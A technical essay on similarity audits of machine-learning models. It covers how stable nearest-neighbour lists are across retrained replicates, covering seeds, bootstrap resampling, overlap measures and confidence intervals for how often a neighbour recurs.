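# Neighbours that recur across retrained models: bootstrap and multi-seed consensus in similarity audits

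## Neighbour lists as evidence of which cases a model treats alike

A similarity audit examines which cases a machine-learning model treats as alike. The auditor picks one case, ranks the others by how close they lie to it in the model's internal representation, and reads the nearest few. Hospitals have begun to use such lists to find past patients who resemble a new one, and scholars use them to study the language of courts and newspapers. A known weakness of the lists is that some neighbours usually change when a developer retrains the model and changes only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. One remedy is to train the model many times, keep the neighbours that recur, and report how often each does.

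### From a case to a neighbour list

An embedding is the vector of numbers by which a model represents a word, text or case. Some models are built only to produce embeddings. For example, word2vec, a method from 2013, learns a vector for each word by training a small network to predict the words around it. Other models produce embeddings as a step towards another output. A network that sorts patients into short and long hospital stays passes each record through a series of layers, and an auditor can use the activations of one hidden layer, often several hundred numbers, as the patient's embedding. These numbers rarely mean anything individually, and the information is in the vector's direction relative to other vectors.

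Most audits measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors x and y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For x = (3, 4) and y = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling y to (8, 6) leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine depends only on direction. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction.

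To build a neighbour list, the auditor computes the similarity between a query case and each of N candidate cases, then keeps the k most similar candidates. The auditor chooses k; studies of word embeddings often use ten.

Cosine similarity is not always the right measure of which cases a model treats alike. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed regularised linear models and derived cases in which the cosines are arbitrary. Many recommender models, for example, predict a user's rating from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying the first entry of every item vector by ten and dividing the first entry of every user vector by ten changes the cosines between items but leaves every prediction the same. The items (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a cosine of 0.80, which rises to 0.99 when they become (10, 2)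 and (20, 1). For some models, both versions score equally well on the training objective.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), a reply, accepts the finding but limits it to cases where training optimises something other than what the auditor measures. It argues that the freedom disappears when every embedding has length one. Cosine distance (one minus the cosine) is then half the squared Euclidean distance, so the two measures rank neighbours identically. An auditor should find out which case applies before reading any neighbour list.

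### What an auditor concludes from the list

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes the use of neighbour lists as explanation by example, credits the suggestion to Caruana and colleagues in 1999, and compares it to the way doctors cite case studies to support a planned treatment. Such lists are worth taking seriously because the layers above a hidden layer in a simple layered network receive only the embedding, so two cases with nearly identical embeddings will normally get nearly the same output. Auditors therefore read a neighbour list as a claim that the model treats these cases as alike for the task it learned.

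In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 1,522 cardiology patients at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. They fine-tuned BioClinical-BERT, a language model for medical text, to predict from the first day's records whether a patient would stay longer than three days. They then compared the model's embeddings by cosine similarity to find past patients who resembled a new admission. In a pilot of 25 intensive-care cases, clinicians saw the three most similar past patients at admission.

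Suppose the new patient is a child with a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. If the three listed patients had the same defect and the same repair, an auditor would conclude that the model groups patients by heart condition. If they had quite different heart diseases and shared only a course of physiotherapy, the auditor would suspect that the model's groupings reflect how the hospital delivers care. The physiotherapy example is realistic, because when Rigny and colleagues sorted patients into three clusters by their embeddings, the leading "primary diagnoses" in every cluster included physical therapy and dietary counselling.

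These lists are harder to interpret than the paper's summary suggests. Rigny and colleagues conclude that diagnosis drives the top match and that complications matter more in wider sets. But in their table, agreement on the primary diagnosis rises from 0.23 for the single closest patient to 0.33 for the closest ten, while agreement on complications falls from 0.52 to 0.47. Agreement on procedures falls from 0.87 to 0.65. A separate score based on hierarchical matching falls from 0.65 to 0.56, which fits their conclusion better.

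In the same table, the closest past patient had an average cosine similarity of 0.724 to the query, an angle of about 44 degrees, so even the closest match was far from nearly identical. The average over the closest ten was 0.720. Because these values are so close, a slight shift in the embeddings could plausibly change which patients make the top three. Rigny and colleagues report a perfect stability score for their clusters, but it covers repeated runs of the clustering step, not retraining of the model that produces the embeddings.

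A neighbour list also has k members even when none of them is close to the query. Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, address this with a similarity threshold. Their system searches more than 2,000 past discussions from tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists agree on a cancer treatment, and reports when no past case is similar enough. Two expert haematologists also scored the top retrieved cases on disease, phase of therapy, earlier treatments and age, and confirmed that they were clinically similar. Their scoring is a useful check on whether the listed cases resemble the query, but it doesn't show whether another training run would have listed the same ones.

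*Rheumatic Digital Twin*, a proposal for decision support in rheumatology, assumes that proximity in the embedding space indicates clinical similarity, so a therapy that worked for a patient's close neighbours might be recommended for that patient too. The distances themselves give readers little help in judging how far to trust a neighbour, so people look at which cases are on the list. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), which describes a tool that shows users the nearest training examples, acknowledges that distance in the learned space is not a meaningful or familiar value to them.

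In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (2018), Antoniak and Mimno trained word embeddings on several collections of text and listed the ten words closest to "marijuana" in each. In opinions from a US federal appeals court, the list included "cocaine", "heroin" and "kilograms"; in posts from a science forum on Reddit, it included "tobacco" and "caffeine". Antoniak and Mimno pointed out that a second training run, or a slightly different set of documents, might not produce the same words. Without checking this, they argued, nobody can confidently infer from the lists that the court sees marijuana as a hard drug and the forum's users do not.

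### How much two lists share

Comparing runs requires a measure. A replicate is a model trained afresh by the same recipe (the same architecture, data source, hyperparameters and code) with a new seed, a resampled corpus, or both. Let A and B be the neighbour lists that two models give for one query case, each with k members. Overlap is the share of the k neighbours that the lists have in common:

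overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / k

Jaccard similarity divides the same count by the number of distinct cases in the two lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Overlap and Jaccard similarity (J) both run from 0, for lists with nothing in common, to 1, for lists with the same members. Two lists of length k contain 2k − |A ∩ B| distinct cases, so J = overlap / (2 − overlap). Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) point out in *Link Prediction or Perdition* that each measure therefore determines the other, and they prefer overlap because it is easier to interpret. Two lists of ten that share five cases have an overlap of 0.50 and a Jaccard similarity of 5/15, or 0.33.

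Names for these measures vary, so a reader who compares figures has to check the formula. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses the term "k-NN overlap" for a Jaccard index, and *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) measures the share of neighbours that differ. Neither overlap nor Jaccard takes the order of neighbours into account, a limit that the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes for Jaccard. If two lists are identical except that the first and tenth neighbours have traded places, both measures still equal 1.

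The best-known illustration comes from Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*. They trained word2vec three times on arts coverage from the New York Times, with different random initialisations, and listed the ten nearest neighbours of the word "international". The first and second lists share four words, the first and third share three, and the second and third share five, so the average overlap is 0.40. Only "metropolitan" and "national" appear in all three lists. Of the twenty different words listed, twelve appear only once, including "philadelphia", "whitney" and "jazz". A reader who had only the third model might have remarked on the link between "international" and "jazz", which is missing from the other two lists.

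The example also shows why one should convert each overlap to a Jaccard value before averaging. The three Jaccard values are 0.250, 0.176 and 0.333, with a mean of 0.253, while converting the mean overlap of 0.40 gives 0.250. The difference is tiny here but grows when some pairs agree far more than others.

"International" occurred 106 times in that corpus, so it was not a rare word. Wendlandt and colleagues found more generally that frequency is a poor guide to which words have stable neighbours. Across ten word2vec models trained on another corpus, words of middling frequency varied widely in stability. In a much larger comparison covering several corpora and algorithms, a regression on raw frequency alone explained under 1% of the variation in stability. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a common kind of case has a dependable neighbour list.

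Neighbour lists also vary between runs in models newer than word2vec. Méroué and colleagues trained models that embed the entities of knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as which city is the capital of which country. Two runs of one such model, DistMult, shared on average 5.6 of an entity's ten nearest neighbours. Its standard accuracy score had a mean of 0.312 over five runs and a standard deviation of 0.002, so ordinary performance testing would not have revealed the instability. In *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026) compared repeated runs of five methods that embed the points of a network, using vectors of 4 to 4,096 numbers. They report that the Jaccard similarity of neighbour lists hardly ever came close to 1.

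Schumacher and colleagues also used a more lenient measure, which doesn't require the two lists to contain the same neighbours. It pools the neighbours from two runs and compares the query's cosine similarities to them in one run with those in the other. For four of the five methods, this score tended towards its maximum even though the lists kept changing. The score may overstate how stable the underlying geometry is, because near neighbours tend to have high similarities in both runs. If two neighbours have similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 in one run and 0.7 and 0.8 in the next, their order has reversed but the score is still 0.99. Membership matters more to an auditor who reads names off a list, and *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* concludes that a hypothesis drawn from one model need not hold for another trained with the same algorithm on the same data.

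### A running example, and the proposal

In this invented example, an agency holds 1,000 decided appeals and uses a model to help sort new ones. An auditor takes a new appeal as the query case, sets k = 3, and obtains a neighbour list from the deployed model. The developer then trains five replicates, and the auditor repeats the search in each.

| Model | Nearest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
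| Deployed model | P | R | S |
| Replicate 1 | P | R | T |
| Replicate 2 | P | T | R |
| Replicate 3 | P | T | U |
| Replicate 4 | P | R | T |
| Replicate 5 | T | P | V |

Case S appears only on the deployed model's list. Case T appears on the lists of all five replicates but not on the deployed model's. An auditor who saw only the top row would have reported S as a case that the model treats like the new appeal, and would not have looked at T's file.

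Antoniak and Mimno recommended averaging cosine similarities over about 20 models, each trained on a bootstrap corpus made by sampling documents from the original corpus with replacement until it has the same number of documents. An auditor could do something similar with neighbour lists by retraining the model many times by the same recipe and counting how many replicates list each case. The auditor would then keep the cases that recur and report how often each one does.

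Whether that improves on the single list depends on how precise the count is, what a high count allows the auditor to believe, and which model the result describes. T appeared in all five replicates, but five is a small sample, and a sixth replicate might leave T out. Replicates can also agree with one another for reasons that have little to do with the merits of an appeal. Finally, the agency decides appeals with the help of the model in the top row and will never use the five replicates to sort them.

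## What changes between runs: seeds, document order, resampled data and hardware

The developer in the appeals example could have trained all five replicates on the same appeals and changed only the seed, which would show the auditor whether T's place on the list depends on chance in training. Drawing a fresh sample of appeals for each replicate would also show whether T's place depends on a few files that happened to be in the training data. Even a change of graphics processor can alter the lists. An audit therefore has to state what varied between the replicates, because appearing in all five lists means something different in each case.

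### What the seed controls

A training program uses random numbers at several points, and one seed usually fixes them all. Training starts from random initial weights and adjusts them in many small steps, so different starting weights can lead to different embeddings that fit the data about equally well. Part of that difference is harmless, because rotating all the embeddings together changes their coordinates but leaves every cosine, and so every neighbour list, unchanged. Méroué and colleagues compare lists instead of raw embeddings for this reason.

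Data order matters because most networks adjust their weights after each small batch of data, so the same documents in another order lead to different adjustments. Antoniak and Mimno expected word2vec to give more influence to the documents it processes early. GloVe, another word embedding method, first counts how often words occur near each other in the whole corpus, then learns from those counts. Reordering the documents leaves the counts almost unchanged.

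Negative sampling supplies false examples for training. Word2vec learns to distinguish words that occur together from randomly paired words. A knowledge-graph model learns to score a true fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, above false ones made by replacing an entity with a random one. Different false examples push the embeddings in different directions.

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units for each batch so that the network doesn't rely on any one of them. Some programs also randomly skip occurrences of very common words, and some use a faster, randomised version of a matrix calculation.

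A developer can also leave a seed fixed without noticing. The code that Antoniak and Mimno used for one of their four algorithms had a fixed seed built in, and they removed it so that repeated runs on the same corpus could differ. An auditor who overlooks such a seed will mistake the repeated results it produces for evidence of stability.

When only the fine-tuning of a model is repeated, every replicate starts from the same pretrained weights, so comparing them can't show how the neighbour lists would differ after a different pretraining run. For example, Rigny and colleagues fine-tuned their hospital-stay model from BioClinical-BERT, a network that other people had already trained. Fine-tuning it again with a new seed would change the data order and the dropout, but not the BioClinical-BERT weights it starts from.

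### How the bootstrap resamples a corpus

The bootstrap is a general statistical method for estimating how much a result would vary from sample to sample when only one sample is available. It treats the corpus as a stand-in for the larger body of documents that the corpus came from. If the agency trains its model on 1,000 appeals, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw one of the 1,000 appeals at random and copy it into a new corpus.
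2. Return it to the original set, so that it can come up again.
3. Repeat until the new corpus holds 1,000 appeals.
4. Train a replicate on the new corpus by the usual recipe.
5. Use the replicate to embed the original query case and candidate pool, and list the k nearest candidates.
6. Start again with a new corpus for the next replicate.

Some appeals enter a bootstrap corpus several times and others not at all. Each draw misses a given appeal with probability 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of documents. All n draws miss it with probability

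(1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.368

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The approximation is already close at n = 1,000, where the exact value is 0.3677. On average, then, about 63% of the distinct appeals enter each bootstrap corpus: 37% once, 18% twice, and 8% three times or more. Any two bootstrap corpora have about 40% of the original appeals in common (0.632 × 0.632).

The candidate pool stays the same throughout. This is simple for a model that reads text, because it can embed an appeal it never trained on, so case S can appear on a replicate's list even if S was not in that bootstrap corpus. Word2vec has no embedding for a word missing from its training corpus, and most knowledge-graph models have the same limit for entities. A word can therefore drop off a neighbour list just because the replicate's corpus didn't contain it.

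How often this happens depends on which unit the auditor resamples. A defendant's name might occur once in each of 30 sentences in one court opinion and nowhere else. If the auditor resamples whole opinions, the name is missing from about 37% of the bootstrap corpora and occurs 60 times or more in about 26% of them. If the auditor resamples sentences, the name occurs about 30 times in every corpus, give or take five or six, and the chance that it is missing is less than one in a trillion. Antoniak and Mimno call such words "bursty" (locally frequent but globally rare) and predicted that resampling whole documents would magnify their effect. They also removed duplicate documents first, since the method works by removing and multiplying documents.

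Resampling units larger than a document can also make sense. Suppose one law firm filed 40 of the 1,000 appeals and used the same template for all of them. If the auditor resamples single appeals, nearly every bootstrap corpus contains between 28 and 52 of the firm's filings, so any similarity that comes from the template will look dependable. The template is missing from more than a third of the corpora if the auditor instead resamples whole firms, keeping each firm's appeals together. The same reasoning applies to hospital data in which one patient has many records. A large gap between the two versions would show that the neighbour lists depend on a few prolific contributors, though it would not settle whether resampling documents reflects the uncertainty that the auditor cares about.

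### Seeds, order and documents compared in six corpora

Antoniak and Mimno set up three training conditions. In the fixed setting, every model received the same documents in the same order, so only the algorithm's own randomness could change the result. In the shuffled setting, every model received the same documents in a new random order. In the bootstrap setting, every model received its own bootstrap corpus. They applied all three to six corpora that were small by the standards of the field:

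| Corpus | Documents | Average words per document |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, sports (2000) | 8,786 | 708 |
| New York Times, music (2000) | 3,666 | 715 |
| Reddit, AskScience | 331,635 | 44 |
| Reddit, AskHistorians | 63,578 | 66 |
| US Court of Appeals, 4th Circuit | 5,368 | 2,281 |
| US Court of Appeals, 9th Circuit | 9,729 | 2,108 |

The four algorithms differ in where chance enters. Word2vec has random initial weights and random negative samples, and it updates its weights as it moves through the documents. GloVe has random initial weights. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) compresses a table of which words occur in which documents, and its only randomness is in the solver that does this. Positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) compresses a table of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, and it randomly skips occurrences of frequent words.

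Antoniak and Mimno trained 50 models for each combination of algorithm, setting and corpus, or 3,600 in all. They picked 20 prominent query words per corpus, computed each one's cosine similarity to every other word in the vocabulary, and measured how much those similarities varied across the 50 models.

Shuffling the documents added hardly any variation beyond that in the fixed setting. The bootstrap setting increased variation for all four algorithms, but least for PPMI, which already had the most variable similarities in every setting, probably because skipping words at random has much the same effect as losing documents. Cutting a corpus to a fifth of its size also increased variation, as did resampling whole documents instead of sentences.

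Because the cosines varied, the neighbour lists did too. The clearest example is "pregnancy", for which Antoniak and Mimno print the ten nearest neighbours from seven runs of word2vec on bootstrap samples of the 9th Circuit opinions. The first list includes "viability", "abortion" and "fetus", and they note that a reader might conclude that the judges associate pregnancy mostly with viability and abortion. The fifth includes "incarceration" and "visit", which might suggest prisons and family visits instead. The seventh consists mostly of words for relatives and body parts, such as "stepfather", "grandmother", "groin" and "jaw".

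No word appears in all seven lists. "Abortion", "surgery", "tenure" and "visit" appear in four lists each, more than any other word. Of the 40 distinct words, 25 appear only once. Pairs of lists share 2.3 words on average, an overlap of 0.23, and the seventh list shares no words with the first, second or fourth.

"Pregnancy" is an unfavourable case. Antoniak and Mimno also print seven lists for "evolution", from GloVe models trained on bootstrap samples of AskScience. "Selection" comes first in all seven, and "convergent", "evolutionary" and "natural" also appear in every list. The average overlap is 0.76. The two examples differ in query word, algorithm and corpus, so it's unclear which difference matters most. The number of documents probably contributes. The 9th Circuit corpus contains more text than AskScience (roughly 20 million words against 15 million), but it's divided into about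 10,000 long opinions, while AskScience has more than 330,000 short posts. Losing 37% of the opinions can remove most of the corpus's text on a given subject.

*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, a 2024 paper that introduces a method called GloVe-V, makes the general point that a word's position should be less certain when there is less data on the words it occurs with, yet most applications report a single estimate. This point concerns variation in the data, so it is compatible with Wendlandt and colleagues' finding that raw frequency barely predicts stability. A common word can still have unstable neighbours because of the seed, or because most of its occurrences come from a few documents.

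In 2016, Hellrich and Hahn recommended that researchers avoid sampling the corpus, to keep embeddings stable. Antoniak and Mimno reply that they want to measure instability, which artificially stable embeddings would hide. Their reply is convincing for a scholar who wants to learn about the people who wrote a corpus. An auditor of one deployed model has less reason to vary the data, since that model had only one training corpus.

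Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2020), in *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages*, concluded that changing the seed altered word2vec's neighbour lists about as much as resampling the corpus. They used samples of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences in 26 languages, and compared five models trained on different samples with five trained on one sample with different seeds. They may have found no larger effect from resampling because they sampled sentences, which keeps bursty words in most samples, and because a corpus of 100,000 sentences is small enough that the seed alone may change many neighbours.

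Burdick and colleagues also tested how shared text affects neighbour lists. They drew sets of five samples of 500,000 sentences each from English Wikipedia and varied the portion common to all five from 10% to 60%. Neighbour lists agreed more as the common portion grew. Bootstrap corpora overlap because they are drawn from the same documents, so some of the agreement between bootstrap replicates may come from this overlap.

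### One source at a time in knowledge-graph models

In Antoniak and Mimno's shuffled setting, document order varied along with the algorithm's own randomness, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of order. Méroué and colleagues wrote their own training library to measure that effect, because the standard libraries for knowledge-graph models don't separate the sources of randomness. Theirs has separate seeds for initial weights, the order of the training facts, negative sampling and dropout. For each source, they trained five models with different seeds and kept the other three sources fixed. In a further group, they changed all four seeds together.

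The study covered seven models. TransE and RotatE represent a relation such as "has capital" as a geometric move from one entity to another. DistMult and ComplEx score a fact by multiplying the entries of its embeddings, and ConvE, RGCN and a transformer are neural networks. The data came from three collections of facts: FB15k-237 (from Freebase, a general database), WN18RR (from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English) and CoDEx-S (from Wikidata).

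The standard accuracy score in this field is the mean reciprocal rank. The model receives an incomplete fact, such as "France has capital ?", and ranks every entity as a possible answer. If the correct answer comes fourth, the model scores 1/4 for that question, and the final score is the average over all questions. When Méroué and colleagues varied all four seeds, the score's standard deviation over five runs was 0.006 or less in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset they report. The largest standard deviation was 0.039, for RotatE on WN18RR, where the mean score was 0.326.

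Neighbour lists were much less stable. On FB15k-237, for example, DistMult runs shared 5.6 of ten neighbours. Méroué and colleagues found neighbours by Euclidean distance and report that cosine distance gave similar results.

Changing any one of the four seeds made the lists unstable. No single seed stood out across the three datasets, and changing all four together made the lists about as unstable as changing one. Instability varied more between models than between seeds. These results suggest that once something disturbs training, the runs drift apart by an amount that depends mostly on the model. They also help explain why shuffling seemed harmless in the word-embedding study. Random initial weights or negative samples had already separated the runs, so a new document order added little. A developer who fixes the initial weights but lets the data order vary should therefore expect little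 gain in stability.

Méroué and colleagues then kept every seed fixed and changed only the hardware, training each model on five types of Nvidia graphics processor, from the GTX 1080 Ti to the A100. The lists changed about as much as they did with new seeds. Rounding is a likely reason. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and different processors split the work differently. These tiny differences can grow over many thousands of training steps. Some operations vary even between two runs on the same processor, so an auditor who wants to attribute a change to the processor type should also repeat a run on one machine. A company that rents cloud computers may not be able to reproduce a neighbour list if it records only the seed.

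Tuning a model for accuracy doesn't reliably make its neighbours more stable. Méroué and colleagues searched over embedding sizes and learning rates, then compared the most accurate, median and least accurate of the settings that passed a minimum accuracy. The least accurate tended to be the least stable, but the most accurate were not consistently more stable than the median.

Pairwise overlap leaves open how many cases every run agrees on. For this Méroué and colleagues define Consistency@K, the share of a list of length K that is common to all n runs:

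Consistency@K = |L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ| / K

Here L₁ to Lₙ are the lists that the n runs return for one query. A companion measure, Homogeneity@K, divides the same count by the number of distinct entries across all the lists, so it also falls when the remaining entries differ more between runs.

Méroué and colleagues apply both measures to a model's predictions, the ten entities it ranks highest as answers to an incomplete fact. For RotatE on FB15k-237, nearly a quarter of the questions had a Consistency@10 of 0, meaning that no entity was in the top ten in all five runs. Only 54 of the 40,932 questions received the same ten answers in every run. TransE was much steadier, though 16% of its questions had a Consistency@10 of 0.5 or less. Voting across runs reduced this disagreement but did not eliminate it.

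The same formula, applied to neighbour lists, gives 0 for the seven "pregnancy" lists and 0.4 for the seven "evolution" lists. In the appeals example, all five replicates' lists contain P and T, so their Consistency@3 is 2/3. Their Homogeneity@3 is 2/5, because the lists contain five different cases in total.

Adding a run can lower Consistency@K but never raise it, so values from different numbers of runs are not comparable. If each run independently has a 90% chance of listing a given case, the probability that every run lists it is 0.59 with five runs and 0.12 with twenty.

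### Sentence encoders and the limits of aggregate scores

Sentence encoders, which produce one embedding per sentence, are closer than word2vec to the models an auditor of case files would meet. de la Selle (2026), in *From Transcription to Semantic Corpus Analysis*, trained such encoders for Latin and Ancient Greek to find passages in which early Christian writers quote or echo the Bible. One of the two training methods embeds each sentence twice with different dropout, then trains the model to bring the two embeddings together and push away those of the other 31 sentences in the batch.

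Chance plays a larger part in this method than in ordinary training. Dropout creates the pairs that the model learns from, and the sentences used as negative examples depend on what is in each batch. Changing the data order therefore changes the negative examples too, so an experiment cannot vary the two separately. The other method randomly deletes 60% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a sentence and trains the model to restore the original.

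de la Selle retrained one encoder with three seeds and measured how its scores varied. The two best encoders differed by 0.02 to 0.03 on measures of how well they detect a biblical reuse, and the variation between seeds was of the same order. A single run of each is therefore weak evidence about which of the two detects better.

The study also bootstraps the test sentences while keeping the trained model fixed. The resulting intervals show how a score might change with other test sentences, but they don't measure the effect of retraining, including retraining on bootstrap corpora.

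These scores are also aggregates. One of them, Hits@10, is the share of quoting sentences that have a correct Bible verse among their ten nearest. De la Selle tested three encoders on a work by Augustine: one trained on that work, one on another work by Augustine, and one on a work by Jerome. All three scored 0.74. Each list needs only one correct verse to count, so the other nine could differ completely between the encoders without affecting the score. To learn whether an encoder's neighbours are stable, an auditor has to save the lists from each run and compare them.

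### Separating seed variance from data variance

When a developer trains one model per bootstrap corpus, each replicate has its own documents and usually its own seed, so a change in the neighbour list could come from either. A crossed design separates the two effects by training models with several seeds on each bootstrap corpus.

Suppose the agency's developer draws three bootstrap corpora and trains three replicates on each, using the same three seeds. The auditor records the cosine similarity between the new appeal and case R in every replicate:

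| Bootstrap corpus | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Only the seed changes within a row, so the seed variance is the variance of the three values in each row (the sum of squared deviations from the row mean, divided by two). It is 0.0004 in every row. Seed 2 gives the highest value in row A and the lowest in rows B and C. This can happen because a seed only selects a set of random choices, and those choices need not affect different documents in the same way.

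The row means vary mainly because the documents differ. Their variance is 0.0025, but a little of that is left over from the seeds, since each mean averages only three of them. The auditor subtracts this remainder:

data variance = 0.0025 − 0.0004/3 ≈ 0.0024

The standard deviation is therefore 0.02 for seeds and about 0.05 for data, and the data account for about 86% of the total variance. If the developer had trained nine seeds on the original corpus, the auditor would probably have seen a spread of about 0.02 and judged the similarity quite precise. But changing the documents can move the similarity by 0.10, which is the difference between the means of corpora A and B in the table.

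One could also subtract the variance in a fixed setting from the variance in a bootstrap setting, using results like those of Antoniak and Mimno. This is only approximate, because a bootstrap corpus contains about 37% fewer distinct documents than the original, and seeds may matter more when there is less distinct text to learn from. The crossed design avoids this problem by measuring both variances on bootstrap corpora.

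The auditor can compare neighbour lists in the same way. Nine replicates form 36 pairs, of which nine share a corpus and 27 do not. If pairs that share a corpus have an average overlap of 0.80 and the other pairs average 0.50, changing the documents has made the lists less alike. The disagreement cannot be split into 0.20 from seeds and 0.30 from data, because losses of overlap do not add up as variances do. In the experiments of Méroué and colleagues, each source alone reduced overlap about as much as all of them together.

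Three corpora are enough to illustrate the method but too few to measure data variance well. If the row means follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.03 to 0.31. Adding seeds barely helps, because there are still only three row means. A developer who has a budget of 18 replicates and mainly wants to measure data variance would do better to train two seeds on each of nine corpora than six seeds on each of three.

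## Neighbour frequency and how precisely a few runs can estimate it

Once the developer has trained the replicates and noted what varied between them, the auditor can count how often each case recurs. Neighbour frequency is the share of replicates in which a given case appears in the query case's neighbour list. If c of the m replicates list the case:

neighbour frequency = c / m

In the appeals example, m is 5. Cases P and T each have a frequency of 5/5, R has 3/5, and U and V each have 1/5. S has 0/5 because only the deployed model lists it, and the count excludes that model. Each replicate lists exactly three cases, so the frequencies add up to 3, and one case can gain a place only when another loses one.

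Like overlap, the count does not depend on position. P and T both have a frequency of 1, although P came first in four of the five replicates and T in only one. An auditor who cares which case comes first can repeat the count with k = 1, which gives 4/5 for P and 1/5 for T. Méroué and colleagues also tried rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top of a list, and again found their models unstable.

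### How frequencies determine overlap

The counts contain everything needed to work out the average overlap between replicates. If c replicates list a case, then c(c − 1)/2 pairs of replicates share it. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs in all, and each pair compares k places. Adding up over all cases and cancelling the halves gives:

mean overlap = Σ c(c − 1) / (k m(m − 1))

For the appeals, the sum is 20 + 20 + 6 + 0 + 0 = 46 and the denominator is 3 × 5 × 4 = 60, so the mean overlap is 0.77. Comparing the lists directly gives the same answer. Replicates 1, 2 and 4 list the same three cases, so three of the ten pairs of replicates share all three cases and the other seven share two.

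The formula approaches the sum of the squared frequencies divided by k as the number of replicates grows. For only five replicates, this approximation gives 0.81, which is too high because it also compares each list with itself.

Individual case frequencies can't be calculated from the mean overlap. Suppose k is ten and the mean overlap is 0.50. Five cases might appear in every list while the other five places go to different cases each time, or twenty cases might each appear in half the lists. An auditor could rely on five cases in the first situation but none in the second. This is the main reason to report individual case frequencies as well as the mean overlap.

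### What five replicates can establish

A count such as 5/5 only estimates the true frequency, which is the share of lists that would include the case if the developer kept training replicates forever. If the replicates are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin.

An exact 95% interval contains the true frequencies that are reasonably compatible with the count. If T's true frequency is f, it appears in all five lists with probability f⁵. This probability falls to 2.5% when f is 0.48, so the interval runs from 0.48 to 1. In general, the lower limit for a case that appears in all m lists is 0.025^(1/m).

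| Replicates | Case in every list | Case in 60% of lists | Case in no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 to 1 | 0.15 to 0.95 | 0 to 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1 | 0.26 to 0.88 | 0 to 0.31 |
| 25 | 0.86 to 1 | 0.39 to 0.79 | 0 to 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.93 to 1 | 0.45 to 0.74 | 0 to 0.07 |

With five replicates, T might be missing from about half of all future lists, and R's frequency could be almost anything. About half of all models trained by this recipe might list S, even though it looks like a fluke.

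The auditor also cannot say that T recurs more often than R. Only two replicates list one case without the other, and both list T. If the two cases had equal true frequencies, two such replicates would still list the same case half the time.

Raising the lower limit to 0.90 takes 36 replicates that all list the case, and raising it to 0.95 takes 72. Mid-range frequencies are harder to estimate precisely. With m replicates, the interval extends roughly 1/√m on either side, so estimating such a frequency to within 0.10 takes about 100 replicates, which is a lot for a model that takes days to train.

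Researchers often use fewer runs because they want averages, in which much of the error for individual entities cancels. Méroué and colleagues, for example, used five seeds and averaged overlaps over all 14,541 entities in the Freebase data. Schumacher and colleagues trained 30 models for each combination of method, real dataset and vector size. Even if a neighbour appeared in all 30 lists, the lower confidence limit for its frequency would be only 0.88.

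Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, a master's thesis based on more than 10,000 trained models, found that two runs are enough to measure the overall instability of a training method on a corpus. However, they are almost useless for estimating how often a particular neighbour recurs, since a neighbour that appears in both lists could have a true frequency as low as 0.16.

The intervals also assume that each replicate is an independent draw from the recipe. The nine replicates of the crossed design are not independent, because they share three corpora. If a case appears in all nine lists, the formula gives a lower limit of 0.66. If the case's appearance depended only on the corpus, the nine lists would amount to three observations, with a lower limit of 0.29. Developers who resample the corpus and want precise frequencies should therefore give every replicate its own corpus.

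### Chance, and reading thousands of pairs at once

If a model picked its neighbours at random, each case would appear in a list with probability k/N, which is 3/1,000, or 0.003, for the appeals. A case that appears once is no evidence against chance, because five random lists of three would also produce about fifteen single appearances. Repeated appearances are evidence against chance, because the probability that a particular case appears in at least two of five random lists is about 0.00009, and the probability that it appears in at least three is about 0.0000003.

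If the auditor uses each of the 1,000 appeals as the query in turn, there are about a million pairs of query and candidate. Random lists would produce about 90 pairs with a count of two or more, and probably none with three or more. R's count of 3/5 is therefore well beyond chance even in a search that large. But exceeding k/N shows very little, since any model that has learned something about the appeals will do so, even if what it learned is irrelevant to their merits.

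A more serious problem is that some unstable neighbours will look stable by luck. Suppose each of the 1,000 queries has four candidates with a true frequency of 0.5. Each candidate has a 1/32 chance of appearing in all five lists, so about 125 of the 4,000 query-candidate pairs will score a perfect 5/5. An auditor who selects the perfect scores will include all 125. With ten replicates, about four of these pairs would appear in all ten lists.

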